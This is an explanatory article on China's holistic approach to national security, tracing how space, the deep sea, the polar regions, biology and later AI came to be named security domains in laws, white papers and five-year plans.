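# New domains security and artificial intelligence in China's national security doctrine

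## China's holistic approach to national security

The holistic approach to national security (总体国家安全观) is the doctrine under which the Chinese Communist Party has organised security policy since 2014. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, set it out in a speech on 15 April of that year. It extends well beyond armies and borders to many security domains, the fields that official texts name as part of national security, such as food, finance and data. Officials have added domains over the years. Some of the later additions are grouped as new domains security (新型领域安全), which in a 2020 education outline meant space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology. Artificial intelligence entered the doctrine later, by other routes.

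The doctrine's English name has changed, though its Chinese name has stayed the same. Zhang's *Xi outlines new strategy to protect nation* (2014), a report in the state newspaper China Daily the day after the speech, called it an "overall national security outlook". An early official translation of the speech is titled *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021), and a newer one is titled *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (Xi, 2025). China Daily (2025) also used "holistic approach" for the government's white paper on national security. The Center for Strategic Translation, an American non-profit that translates Party documents, prefers "total" in its glossary entry *Total National Security Paradigm* because the doctrine's idea of security is so broad. "Holistic approach" is the current official English name, and the others are synonyms for it.

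### The speech and the commission

The speech opened the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a new body that the Party's Central Committee had decided to create at a plenum, or full meeting, in November 2013. Xi said at the time that China had to defend its sovereignty and interests abroad while protecting political security and social stability at home, and that its existing security institutions were inadequate for this. His explanation is reprinted in Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025), a study reader for Party members. In January 2014 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, put Xi in charge of the commission, with the premier and the head of the legislature as deputies. The commission answers to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, according to the Xinhua report that Erickson reproduced in *It's Official* (2014). It is therefore a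 Party organ that ranks above the ministries.

In the speech Xi gave each of five elements a function:

- people's security is the purpose;
- political security is the foundation, or "fundamental task" in the official English;
- economic security is the base on which the rest stands;
- military, cultural and social security are the safeguards;
- international security is the outside support, which China should promote.

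(The official translations have "public security" in the fourth line. The Chinese term, 社会安全, means the security of society and has nothing to do with welfare payments.)

Xi then named eleven kinds of security that a single system should integrate: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, scientific and technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. He also told officials to attend to both internal and external security, and to both traditional and non-traditional security, among other pairs. Traditional threats are threats to territory or from foreign armed forces, while non-traditional threats are those that military tools cannot resolve.

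The security scholar Liu Yuejin, in *非传统的总体国家安全观* (2014), saw the doctrine as a real break with earlier policy. Around the turn of the century, Chinese officials had promoted a "new security concept" of mutual trust and cooperation, but it dealt only with foreign relations. Liu credited the 2014 doctrine with bringing domestic and foreign, old and new threats into one scheme. The Center for Strategic Translation finds a difference more of scale than of concept, since Party leaders from Mao onward had warned of "peaceful evolution", the subversion of communist rule from within. The two judgments are compatible, because the fears were old but Xi added a system for sorting them and a body to manage it.

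The commission's main work is coordination. In April 2018, Xi, its chairman, told it to ensure that security policies were carried out and to keep improving its capacity for planning (*Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security*, 2021). Below the commission, responsibility runs through the Party hierarchy. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article by Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security (China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence ministry), cites two sets of Party regulations that specify who leads and who implements security work. One makes Party committees answerable for national security in their own areas.

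### Political security

Political security is the security of Communist Party rule, the socialist system and official ideology. The fullest public account is in a study outline of about 150 pages that the commission's office and the Party's propaganda department issued in April 2022 for officials at every level. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security* is an English translation of its chapter on political security. According to the outline, political security at its most basic means safeguarding the Party's "ruling position and leadership status" and the institutions of Chinese socialism. No other field of security, including military security, has its own chapter.

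A 2021 question-and-answer column in People's Daily, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS as *Why Is Political Security the Foundation of National Security?*, makes the case for ranking political security first. It starts with the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011, in which governments fell and, according to the column, disorder and poverty followed. The column argues that every other kind of security depends on political security, because a country in political turmoil cannot protect its interests or develop. It compares political security to the heart, since the strength of the rest of the body is no help once the heart stops.

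Much of this argument depends on treating the security of the country and the security of its ruling party as the same thing. An outsider might accept that state collapse is ruinous but doubt that a change of ruling party amounts to collapse. The doctrine does not separate the Party from the state in this way. A study guide from the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes the Party, the people and the state as a single community, and quotes Xi as saying that people's security is central and political security is its fundamental guarantee. The principles "people's security is the purpose" and "political security comes first" can conflict unless one accepts that the three form a single community.

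The Chinese wording also emphasizes the state. *Guojia* (国家), the word translated as "national", denotes a political community, and the Center for Strategic Translation would prefer to translate "national security" as "state security". The definition in the 2015 National Security Law lists state power first among the things to protect and puts the people's welfare after sovereignty, unity and territory.

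Based on this ranking, the study outline instructs officials to keep non-public risks from growing into public ones, and non-political risks from growing into political ones. If a bank fails or a contaminated medicine reaches hospitals, for example, the official in charge must look beyond the economic or medical problem, ask whether anger over it could turn against the Party, and act before it does. According to the People's Daily column, officials should plan security work in every field from the standpoint of political security, so the rule applies to technical fields too.

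### Coordinating development and security

The second governing principle, which Xi stated in 2014, is that development is the foundation of security and security is the precondition of development. For several years this language stayed within security policy. Local officials had long built their careers on economic growth, and economic planners had their own slogans. The two lines of policy merged in October 2020, when, according to Chen's chronology, a Central Committee plenum wrote "coordinating development and security" into the guiding principles for the five-year plan that began in 2021.

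The principle now gives development and security equal weight. Xi told a Politburo study session in February 2025 that development is a hard truth and that security is one too, according to Xinhua's *习近平主持二十届中共中央政治局第十九次集体学习并发表重要讲话*. The first half of that statement is Deng Xiaoping's slogan for putting growth first. Officials were to plan and implement both together.

In practice, the principle supports both restriction and promotion. A regulator can cite it to hold back a risky product, and an industrial planner can cite it to subsidise the same product, on the ground that dependence on foreign suppliers is a danger. The 2022 study outline makes the second argument at length. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* explains that the outline treats "strangleholds" in supply chains, where foreign governments can cut off key technology, as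 the weak point of China's economy, and technological innovation as a matter of survival. It also questions whether security is the real reason for these policies or whether officials attached security arguments to existing plans to move a reluctant bureaucracy. This is hard to determine from published texts. The principle requires officials to coordinate growth and security but contains no rule for which takes priority when they conflict.

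### How a subject becomes a security domain

Chen describes the doctrine as an "open theoretical system", and its list of domains has grown. The list gains a domain when an authoritative text names one, whether that text is a speech by Xi, a Party decision, a law, a strategy or teaching material. Food security and biosecurity, for example, joined after the 2014 list of eleven kinds of security. The five elements have also changed. The English abstract of the 2025 white paper, on the website of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), lists technological security among the safeguards, alongside military, cultural and social security. The body of the white paper has an even longer list of domains.

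Li Shishi presented the draft National Security Law to the legislature's standing committee in *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明* (2015), saying that it would carry out the new doctrine. He argued that non-traditional fields were becoming more prominent and that national security covered more than at any time in history. Lists of security domains differ between documents because drafters added to them at different times and for different purposes, so a claim that something is a security domain means little unless it specifies a document and a year. Critics such as Blanchette, in *Ideological Security as National Security*, argue that the open-ended list is a problem because the concept now covers nearly all policymaking.

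A subject on the list can gain policy coordination, legislation and public education. Chen's survey of the doctrine's first decade mentions coordination mechanisms for key areas, a National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025, and more than twenty special security laws, including ones on biosecurity and data security. More than 110 other laws and regulations gained or revised security provisions. Every 15 April is now National Security Education Day, with events in schools, companies and villages. A 2022 commentary translated by CSIS describes a research centre for the doctrine, founded in 2021 with the propaganda department's approval, and the growth of national security as a university discipline with its own doctoral students. Chen was reporting on the Party's achievements, and his counts of laws and campaigns do not measure whether anyone is safer.

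The Center for Strategic Translation describes frameworks of this kind as a prerequisite for bureaucratic overhaul in Leninist systems. That seems about right, because a field's place on the list gives ministries grounds to ask for powers, money and laws but doesn't guarantee that they will get them. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law, for example, they added a clause on AI. The clause showed companies that the subject mattered to the leadership, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it.

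### Which texts carry the most weight

Whether a subject is included depends on who named it and where, so the authority of each text matters. The table gives a workable ranking of the texts, from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress and plenum decisions | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | The line that the whole Party must follow |
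| Politburo and Commission readouts | Xi's speech of April 2014 | The leaders' current priorities, usually in summary |
| Laws | National Security Law, 2015 | Legal duties and powers |
| White papers | National security white paper, 2025 | The government's public explanation of its policy |
| Ministers' articles | Chen, 2024 | How the responsible ministry reads the line |
| Textbooks | Study outline, 2022 | What officials and students should learn |
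| Scholars' writings | Liu, 2014 | Interpretation and proposals, binding on nobody |

The Center for Strategic Translation counts documents from Central Committee meetings among the most authoritative in Chinese policymaking, because each condenses the instructions issued since the last meeting into a baseline for the entire Party. Five-year plans are also highly authoritative. They begin as Party recommendations, and according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, they shape budgets, regulatory agendas and officials' incentives for years. The authority of readouts is less clear. The note accompanying CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security* says only that a Politburo study session can signal what the leadership considers important.

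A document's political rank does not determine its practical force. A law ranks below a plenum decision, but a court can apply only the law. The 2022 study outline also carries more weight than its place in the table suggests, because the commission's own office helped compile it, which is not the case for an ordinary university textbook. A topic's absence from a high-ranking text is weak evidence that the doctrine has dropped it, since a short readout can leave out biosecurity without removing it from the doctrine.

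### Safety or security

Nearly every Chinese text on AI is also harder to interpret because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes, readers can tell the two apart only from context. English-speaking engineers usually distinguish safety, which is freedom from unintended harm such as that caused by a malfunction, from security, which is protection against deliberate attack. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers saw a change of emphasis that is lost in the usual Chinese translation, which uses *anquan* in both names.

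The phrase 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) can mean "AI safety" or "AI security". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translated it as "AI safety" in the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, and connected it with warnings from Chinese scientists and Politburo members that AI could have disastrous effects on humanity. "AI security" would instead suggest hackers, foreign rivals and threats to political stability. Both translations are correct, and the drafters may well have meant both. The surrounding text sometimes clarifies the meaning, for instance by listing particular risks or assigning the work to a particular agency. The longer compound *guojia anquan* (国家安全) always means national or state security. A text that places AI under that heading treats it as a security matter, though its drafters may still have accidents and loss of control in mind as well as enemies.

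## How the new domains category was first defined

*习近平关于总体国家安全观论述摘编* (2018), the Party's official compilation of Xi's remarks on the doctrine, reprints his April 2014 list, which did not include space, the deep sea, the polar regions or biology. Legislators added space, the seabed and the polar regions in 2015, and the Ministry of Education had added biology by 2020. Over the same years, diplomats, scholars and soldiers used similar terms for slightly different lists, some of which included AI.

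### The 2015 National Security Law

Legislators discussed space, the deep sea and the polar regions while the law was still in draft. Hsieh Yu-lin (2022), in *淺析中國大陸在「新疆域」之拓展與影響*, an article in Taiwan's air force journal, quotes an argument from the draft's second review that China had real and potential major interests in these places and that the law should cover them. The legislators called them "strategic new frontiers" (战略新疆域). A headline on the People's Daily website on 25 June 2015 used the term "new-type domains" (新型领域), which the education ministry later adopted.

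The outcome was Article 32. In DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), the state commits itself to the peaceful exploration and use of outer space, the international seabed and the polar regions. It must strengthen its capacity for "secure comings and goings", scientific observation and exploitation, expand international cooperation, and protect Chinese activities, assets and other interests there. The article is a single sentence and specifies no agency, licence or penalty. It covers only places beyond China's borders. Territorial waters and maritime rights, which matter far more in China's disputes with its neighbours, come under Article 17.

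Article 25 covers networks separately, and is longer and mostly domestic. It calls for "secure and controllable" core technology, infrastructure and data, and for action against hacking, the theft of secrets and the spread of unlawful or harmful information. Article 59 also subjects online technology products to national security review. The law therefore treats networks largely as something to control at home, while it treats space, the seabed and the poles as places where China should be able to go and work safely.

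Biology has no article of its own, though Article 29 covers public health emergencies along with social stability. None of the twenty articles on security tasks mentions AI, although Article 24 covers "strategic high and new technologies." Article 34 leaves the list open by requiring the state to keep improving its security tasks to meet the needs of economic and social development.

### New frontiers in diplomacy and scholarship

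Diplomats and scholars usually prefer the term "new frontiers" (新疆域). Its first two characters also spell Xinjiang, but the term is unrelated to the region. The idea had appeared in a major Party document by November 2015, when the leadership's proposal for the next five-year plan called for China to take an active part in writing international rules for networks, the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space. The proposal called these areas "new fields" (新领域).

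Xi gave the idea its best-known form in January 2017, in a speech at the United Nations office in Geneva. He said that countries should make the deep sea, the polar regions, outer space and the internet new frontiers for cooperation rather than an arena for contests. He named peace, sovereignty, shared benefits and shared governance as the four principles for this. A later Chinese commentary that Hsieh cites describes peace as the basis, sovereignty as the bottom line, shared governance as the path and shared benefits as the goal.

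Sovereignty is an odd principle for places that belong to no state, but it suits the internet better. In December 2015 Xi had already asked other governments to respect "network sovereignty", each state's right to run the internet on its own territory. The Geneva list therefore grouped the internet, which China was determined to keep under national jurisdiction, with three places outside any state's jurisdiction.

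The internet also differs from the others in being man-made. In *大国争锋信息时代新疆界*, a commentary for the Global Times website, the scholar Shen Yi nevertheless treats it as a space, the fifth domain of human activity after land, sea, air and outer space. He says it consists of physical infrastructure, code and the digital identities of the people who interact there. That description makes it easier to call the internet a frontier, since people can at least be said to act "in" it.

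Scholars took up the term without agreeing on its scope. Jia Zifang (2017), in *关于中国国际关系新疆域研究的几点思考*, listed air and space, the oceans, the polar regions and networks, and complained that research on them relied on weak sources and lagged behind what China was already doing. Jia wanted the field to study how new technology was changing each area, such as how better satellites affected national power, but did not list AI as a separate area. According to a briefing from Centrum Balticum (2026), a Finnish think tank, "strategic new frontiers" has never had an official definition. The briefing lists the usual four areas and mentions AI separately, as a "disruptive" technology in which China wants to stay at the leading edge.

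In a 2021 text, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, wrote that they expected threats to national security to emerge in new frontiers such as the polar regions, the deep sea, the internet, AI and space. They reasoned that these areas have no clear geographical borders, so traditional ideas of sovereignty do not cover them. The researchers belonged to the think tank's research centre for the doctrine, whose work is discussed in *The idea of China*, a book by Bachulska, Leonard and Oertel that draws on more than 100 interviews with Chinese thinkers. The text was not binding, but the centre's job is to develop the doctrine, so its choice of examples is better evidence of where official thinking was heading than an ordinary journal article would be.

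### The 2020 education outline

The clearest definition of new domains security is in the Ministry of Education's (2020) teaching guidance, *大中小学国家安全教育指导纲要*, which set out what students should be taught about national security from primary school to university. It listed twelve established domains, from political security to the security of overseas interests, and added the "continually expanding" new domains of space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology.

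The ministry describes new domains security as the exploration, development, protection and use of these areas, which it calls the new focus of future international competition. It names two difficulties, technical challenges and participation in international rule-making. To address them, it proposes top-level design (planning from the centre), faster training of specialists and deeper international cooperation. Its short paragraph thus includes both competition and cooperation, which Xi had presented as alternatives in Geneva.

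An appendix breaks each domain down into teaching points:

| Domain | What students should learn about | Threats and difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Resources, scientific exploration, strategic competition | Technical challenges, operating safety, scarce orbits and radio frequencies, debris |
| Deep sea | Resources, scientific exploration | Technical challenges, unknown risks |
| Polar regions | Resources, shipping routes, scientific exploration | Technical challenges, unknown dangers |
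| Biology | Epidemics, laboratory safety, biological weapons and terrorism, genetic resources | Harm to health, the environment, the economy and national interests |

Biology looks out of place because its entries are mostly about stopping something harmful from spreading, while those for the other three domains are about reaching remote areas and using what is there. It was probably included because the outline dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Elsewhere in the outline, the ministry tells teachers to use the response to the epidemic as an example. The outline's categories also overlap, with epidemics appearing again under social security and invasive species under ecological security.

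Network security and the security of science and technology are both among the twelve established domains. The technology domain covers research ethics, dependence on foreign technology and the "double-edged sword" effect of new inventions. Any of these could apply to AI, but the ministry does not mention AI there. Its only mention of AI is in the appendix on military security. There it lists the challenges of a worldwide revolution in military affairs, including an increasingly sharp and complex struggle in "new-type security fields" (新型安全领域) such as space, networks and AI. The ministry introduces the names of the four new domains in primary school, but the line about AI only at university.

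The definition doesn't settle whether the category is limited to four members. In the main text, the list of four ends with 等 (*deng*), which usually means "and so on", and the words "continually expanding" also leave room for additions. The appendix heading lists exactly four members without *deng*, and the appendix gives teaching points only for those four. On a strict reading, AI was outside the category in 2020, but nothing in the text would have prevented the ministry from adding it.

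In November 2021, a more authoritative text, the Central Committee's resolution on the Party's history, listed outer space, deep-sea, polar and biological security among sixteen kinds of security. It did not mention AI, but its list was also open-ended.

### Military usage

In military writing, a field is an area in which armed forces compete. The defence white paper of May 2015, published two months before the National Security Law, told the armed forces to take the sea more seriously, respond to threats in space and build up their cyber forces. In January 2016, an article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, described a battlefield spreading into space, near space, the electromagnetic spectrum, networks, the deep sea and the poles. The writer called these places "global commons", a term from international law for areas that no state owns, and discussed them as places to fight.

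Another PLA Daily article, in November 2021, added "disruptive technologies" to a list of networks, space, the deep sea and the polar regions, and argued that national frontiers existed in all of them. Treating a technology as a frontier in its own right makes sense militarily, because an army can fall behind in AI as easily as in submarines.

Hsieh, who collects these passages, concludes that China talks of cooperation while seeking an advantageous position for a future war. He was writing for Taiwanese officers about their main adversary, and he tends to treat every polar station as a possible military base. Still, the overlap between civilian and military plans is well documented. In December 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, made space, networks and the oceans priorities for joint civilian and military development. The projects included heavy polar icebreakers, deep-sea stations,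 floating nuclear power platforms, communications satellites and heavy-lift rockets, most of which would be as useful to scientists as to a navy.

Xi used another term in March 2024, when he called on the armed forces to improve their strategic capabilities in "emerging fields" (新兴领域). The government's white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), uses the same term as the heading of a section mostly about civilian risks.

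### Four similar terms

Two of the terms, 新型 (*xinxing*, "new-type") and 新兴 (*xinxing*, "emerging"), differ in pronunciation only in the tone of the second syllable, and an English translator could reasonably translate either as "new". The table gives one leading use of each term.

| Term | Document and year | Members named | AI included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 新疆域, new frontiers | Xi's Geneva speech, 2017 | Deep sea, polar regions, outer space, internet | No |
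| 新型领域, new domains | Education outline, 2020 | Space, deep sea, polar regions, biology | No |
| 新型安全领域, new-type security fields | Education outline, military security, 2020 | Space, networks, AI | Yes |
| 新兴领域, emerging fields | White paper, 2025 | Networks, data, AI, biosecurity, nuclear safety | Yes |

Space is in the first three lists but not in the white paper's section on emerging fields, and biology is in two of the four. Official writers do not always distinguish the terms. In its appendix, the Ministry of Education describes new domains security as the security of "strategic new frontiers", although its list has biology where Xi's had the internet. The phrase "new security domains" in an English text about China could be a translation of any of these terms, and only the Chinese original will show whether the term used includes AI.

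### AI compared with the seabed, the poles and space

The three places in Article 32 belong together for practical reasons. They can be reached only with advanced equipment, and the education ministry lists "technical challenges" first among the difficulties of each. China has built crewed submersibles, one of which can dive to 10,909 metres, and an icebreaker that can break ice while moving forwards or backwards. Treaties apply to all three places but leave gaps. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, left open the question of who owns the continent. The Chinese scholar Yang Jian, whom Hsieh cites, complained in 2017 that activity in the new frontiers was growing faster than the institutions meant to govern it, and that small groups of countries were taking most of the benefits.

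Countries that arrive early also gain influence over those that come later. China joined the Antarctic Treaty in 1983 and opened its first Antarctic research station in February 1985. By that October it had become a consultative party, one of the states that manage Antarctic affairs. China now holds five contract areas for mineral exploration on the international seabed, which Hsieh says is more than any other country. Orbits and radio frequencies are scarce, so a satellite operator that already has them has an advantage over a newcomer.

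Some of this also applies to AI. International rules for it are unsettled, access to the most advanced systems depends on technical capacity, and the countries that lead in building them have more influence over standards. But AI is not a place people can travel to, so a capacity for "secure comings and goings" would mean nothing there. AI companies and their data centres are also on some state's territory and under its laws, unlike the deep seabed, which lies outside every state's jurisdiction. And while two countries cannot mine the same patch of seabed, one country can train a model without preventing another from training a similar one, even if both need scarce chips and electricity.

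Article 32 is meant to protect Chinese people and property in remote and hostile places, whereas an AI system may itself cause harm, and may do so in China.

The ministry included biology, which weakens the objection that AI doesn't belong because it is not a place, since biology isn't one either. An outbreak or a laboratory accident can begin at home, cross borders quickly and result from otherwise useful research. AI poses similar risks, so in this respect it is closer to biosecurity than to the seabed. The ministry therefore had a precedent for including AI in 2020, but it left AI out without giving a reason. It may have thought that the technology and military domains already covered the subject.

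The 2021 text from the research centre uses a different test, the absence of clear geographical borders. AI meets it more easily than Antarctica does, since the Antarctic Treaty applies south of a fixed line at 60 degrees south. Antarctica's ownership is unsettled, whereas AI usually has a known owner but it is uncertain how far its effects will spread. By putting both under one heading, the centre's researchers extended "new frontiers" from places without an owner to anything that crosses borders easily. Finance and climate change would also meet that test, so it alone cannot explain why the list includes AI.

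## How AI became a named security domain

Until 2021, Chinese leaders discussed AI mainly as a technology the country had to master. In November of that year, the Politburo named AI security as a field the state had to govern better, and by May 2025 AI was one of twenty domains in the government's white paper on national security. Officials brought AI into the doctrine through technology policy, network security and public safety, and made little use of the "new domains" category that the Ministry of Education had defined in 2020.

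### From a technology to a field of security

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Most of Xi's published remarks were about research, industry and the chance to lead a technological revolution. He also told officials to guard against AI's potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI was *anquan*, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). Xi was using *anquan* here for a quality that AI systems should have, like reliability, and was not yet describing a separate field of security policy.

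The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2021, lists AI first among seven frontier research areas. The seventh is the exploration of deep space, the deep earth, the deep sea and the polar regions. The plan's section on network security also calls for faster innovation in AI security technology. The plan treats AI security as a branch of network security, and as a matter of research and products more than of rules.

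On 18 November 2021 the Politburo reviewed the National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025. The government has not published the strategy, and the Chinese text of the 2025 white paper gives only its title. In its readout of the meeting, the Politburo called for faster improvement in the governance of biosecurity, network security, data security and AI security (人工智能安全). Of the leadership texts discussed here, this is the earliest to give AI the same standing as recognised domains. The Central Committee's resolution on the Party's history, adopted a week earlier, listed sixteen kinds of security but did not include AI. This may be because the resolution reviewed what the Party had done, while the strategy set tasks for the next five years.

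In the study outline of April 2022, the commission's office explained AI's place more fully in a section on technological security, available in English in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025). Most of the section is about catching up with foreign rivals. It lists AI first among the frontier fields in which China should plan research early, followed by quantum information, integrated circuits, advanced manufacturing, health, brain science, biological breeding, aerospace, and the deep earth and deep sea. It also calls for China to develop technologies that no rival has, so that an enemy could not take the country by surprise.

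Near the end of the section, the compilers discuss harm and group AI with a different set of technologies. They call for an early-warning system for technological security and for quicker legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, drones and service robots. This list omits aerospace and the deep sea and consists of products and techniques that people in China might encounter in a hospital or on the road. The compilers also mention fairness and the effect of technology on jobs.

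Officials often group AI with space and deep-sea technology when they write about it as something to acquire, but usually with networks, data or biotechnology when they write about the damage it could do. The same division appears in the five-year plan.

### Networks, data and public safety

Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022 is the most authoritative text in the sequence, but its security list omits AI. Xi called for stronger security systems for the economy, major infrastructure, finance, networks, data, biology, resources, nuclear matters, space and the sea. He mentioned AI only as an industry to develop. The list was open-ended, and later texts added AI.

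At a meeting chaired by Xi on 30 May 2023, the Central National Security Commission called for better security governance of networks, data and AI. The readout lists the three in a single phrase (网络数据人工智能安全治理), just after political security. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and Chinese regulators were already drafting rules for similar services. This likely explains the commission's attention, although the readout doesn't give a reason.

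In the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the Central Committee ordered the creation of a supervision system for AI safety. The order appears in a paragraph on public safety (公共安全) that also covers disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosecurity and network security. The Committee dealt with generative AI separately, in a passage on governing the internet.

Xi used the public safety heading again on 28 February 2025, at a Politburo study session on building a "Peaceful China". According to *习近平论坚持国家总体安全观* (2025), a compilation of his remarks, he wanted public safety work to shift towards prevention. He listed disaster relief, workplace safety, food and drug safety, network security and AI security as areas to strengthen. In this list *anquan* is closer to the English "safety", since most of the other items involve preventing accidents and contamination. But Xi began the passage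 by putting political security first, so officials could not treat public safety as purely technical.

The Politburo devoted another study session to AI on 25 April 2025. Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and repeated the formula from 2018 that it must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. This time he also listed the means of achieving this: laws, policies, rules for particular uses, ethical guidelines, and systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Monitoring, warning and emergency response are standard parts of Chinese policy on disasters and epidemics, so Xi was applying an existing model of risk management to AI.

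### The 2025 white paper

The government published its white paper on national security on 12 May 2025, seventeen days after that session. The bilingual edition, *China's National Security in the New Era*, lists twenty domains. The first eight are political, military and territorial security, the economy, finance, culture, society, and science and technology. Cyberspace is ninth, followed by food, ecosystems, resources, nuclear security and China's interests abroad. The last six are space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, AI and data.

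The list adds finance, food, AI and data to the sixteen domains in the Ministry of Education's outline. The drafters put finance next to the economy and food near ecosystems and resources. They put AI and data at the end, directly after the four new domains of 2020, which are still in their original order. The drafters may have counted AI and data as the fifth and sixth new domains, or they may have just added the latest entries last. The list has no internal headings that would show which.

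The white paper also says that the list will change as the country develops. In the next sentence, it denies that such broad security amounts to "over-securitization", its English term for treating too many things as security matters. This responds to the criticism that the doctrine covers nearly all policymaking, but the white paper contains no test for deciding what to leave out.

AI appears in several groups elsewhere in the document. The opening survey of the world has a paragraph on non-traditional threats, which ends with security problems in space, the deep sea, the polar regions and cyberspace. The next paragraph lists AI with quantum technology and biotechnology as an example of the "double-edged" effects of a technological revolution. It describes the risks of these technologies as hard to predict and says they could even reshape the world's security landscape. The document thus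 separates places where states have interests, including cyberspace, from technologies that change what states and people can do, including AI.

The official English version of the first paragraph calls the four places "new domains". The Chinese has only 等领域, "and other domains", so the translators added "new". The English therefore appears to revise the 2020 category by replacing biology with cyberspace, a change that is not in the original.

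The section on emerging fields (新兴领域) has a different arrangement. The drafters describe emerging fields as products of technological innovation and "a new frontier for national security", using the term 新疆域 that Xi had applied to the seabed, the poles, space and the internet in 2017. They then leave out the seabed, the poles and space. The section has three parts:

- **Networks, data and AI.** The government says that it has strengthened the coordination of network security, enacted the Data Security Law, and built a system to supervise and assess AI.
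- **Biosecurity.** The measures include emergency plans, research on drugs and vaccines, and closer supervision of biological resources.
- **Nuclear safety.** The government supervises facilities, materials, activities and radioactive substances at every stage.

The subjects in this section pose similar hazards. In each case, people in China use a technology that could cause widespread damage through an accident, misuse or an attack, and the state responds mainly by regulating the users. "Emerging" cannot mean recently added to the doctrine, because nuclear security was already in Xi's list of eleven in 2014. The drafters say that innovation in emerging fields has outpaced security governance. They propose agile governance, different rules for different categories and levels of risk, and rapid response. These measures would be little help with polar security, such as protecting an icebreaker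 crew in the Antarctic.

The official translation also renders the same Chinese word, *anquan*, in two ways in this section. It uses only "security" in "cybersecurity" and "data security", but both safety and security in "AI safety and security", "biosafety and biosecurity" and "nuclear safety and security". The translators thus treat AI, like biology and nuclear power, as something that can do harm both by accident and through deliberate attack.

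The white paper's chapter on international cooperation has a second passage on emerging fields, with a different list. It covers cyberspace, data, AI, outer space, the international seabed and the polar regions, but leaves out biology and nuclear safety. Under AI, the government cites its Global AI Governance Initiative, its export controls on drones, and a United Nations resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Under space, it cites UN votes against an arms race. For the seabed and the poles, it mentions scientific expeditions and negotiations on mining rules and marine biodiversity.

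The two passages use the same Chinese term, so the difference probably comes from the kind of work each describes. Ministries supervise laboratories, reactors and online services at home, while diplomats negotiate international rules for areas where the rules are unsettled, as they were for all the "new frontiers" of 2017. Networks, data and AI appear in both passages because China regulates them at home and wants to shape the international rules for them.

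The white paper also reuses older material. In a passage on new technologies and business models, with wording close to that of the 2022 study outline, it calls for faster legislation on AI, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles, and for balancing capital with labour and technology with employment. The white paper keeps the earlier treatment of AI as a matter of technological security and adds other headings alongside it.

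### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan on 23 October 2025 and published them five days later, according to Xinhua's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). In the translation by CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, point 50 calls for stronger national security capabilities in ten emerging fields: cyberspace, data, AI, biology, ecology, nuclear energy, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low-altitude airspace.

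Apart from ecology, the first six are the fields in the white paper's domestic section, in the same order. Space, the deep sea and the polar regions follow, as in the 2020 outline. The Central Committee therefore joined the two groups under one name, "emerging fields" rather than "new domains". The words "such as" before the list leave room for additions.

Low-altitude airspace is where drones fly and where companies hope to operate air taxis. It is a physical place, like the seabed, but it lies above Chinese territory and is subject to Chinese law. The security problems there come mostly from machines, many of them automated. The study outline had already listed drones alongside AI as subjects for legislation, and the white paper had included drones in its account of AI diplomacy, so the new field was connected to both groups.

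Chen Xiangyang, a senior researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, also drew attention to the addition. A summary of his article in China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* mentions ten "newly designated" domains, including low-altitude security for the first time. "Newly designated" is misleading for the other nine, which were all among the white paper's twenty. The summary also reports his view that China is moving from follower to front-runner in both AI and low-altitude technology. If he is right, China may have named these fields partly because it expects to have more in them to protect.

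The legislature approved the plan itself in March 2026, but the list of ten does not appear in the chapter on the national security system. Chapter 51 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) calls for stronger national security capabilities in emerging fields without naming any. The four chapters on national security and public safety do not mention AI, space, the polar regions or low-altitude airspace, so the drafters did not single out AI for omission.

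Networks, by contrast, have their own section in the chapter on economic security, which covers critical infrastructure, security reviews, cloud services and online content. The planners also called for protecting "new technologies and new applications" from network threats, which could include AI. They grouped the supervision of biotechnology with food and drug safety. Since the plan carries out the Central Committee's recommendations, the October 2025 list remains the best guide to what "emerging fields" means in chapter 51.

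The plan also uses "emerging fields" in other senses. In chapter 54, the term refers to private businesses, social organisations and workers in new kinds of jobs, among whom the Party wants to build its organisation. In chapter 47, the examples are computing facilities and 5G base stations that should use energy more efficiently. Chapter 56 uses the term for military capabilities. Where the plan discusses international rules, the emerging fields are AI, the digital economy, green and low-carbon development, and outer space, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*.

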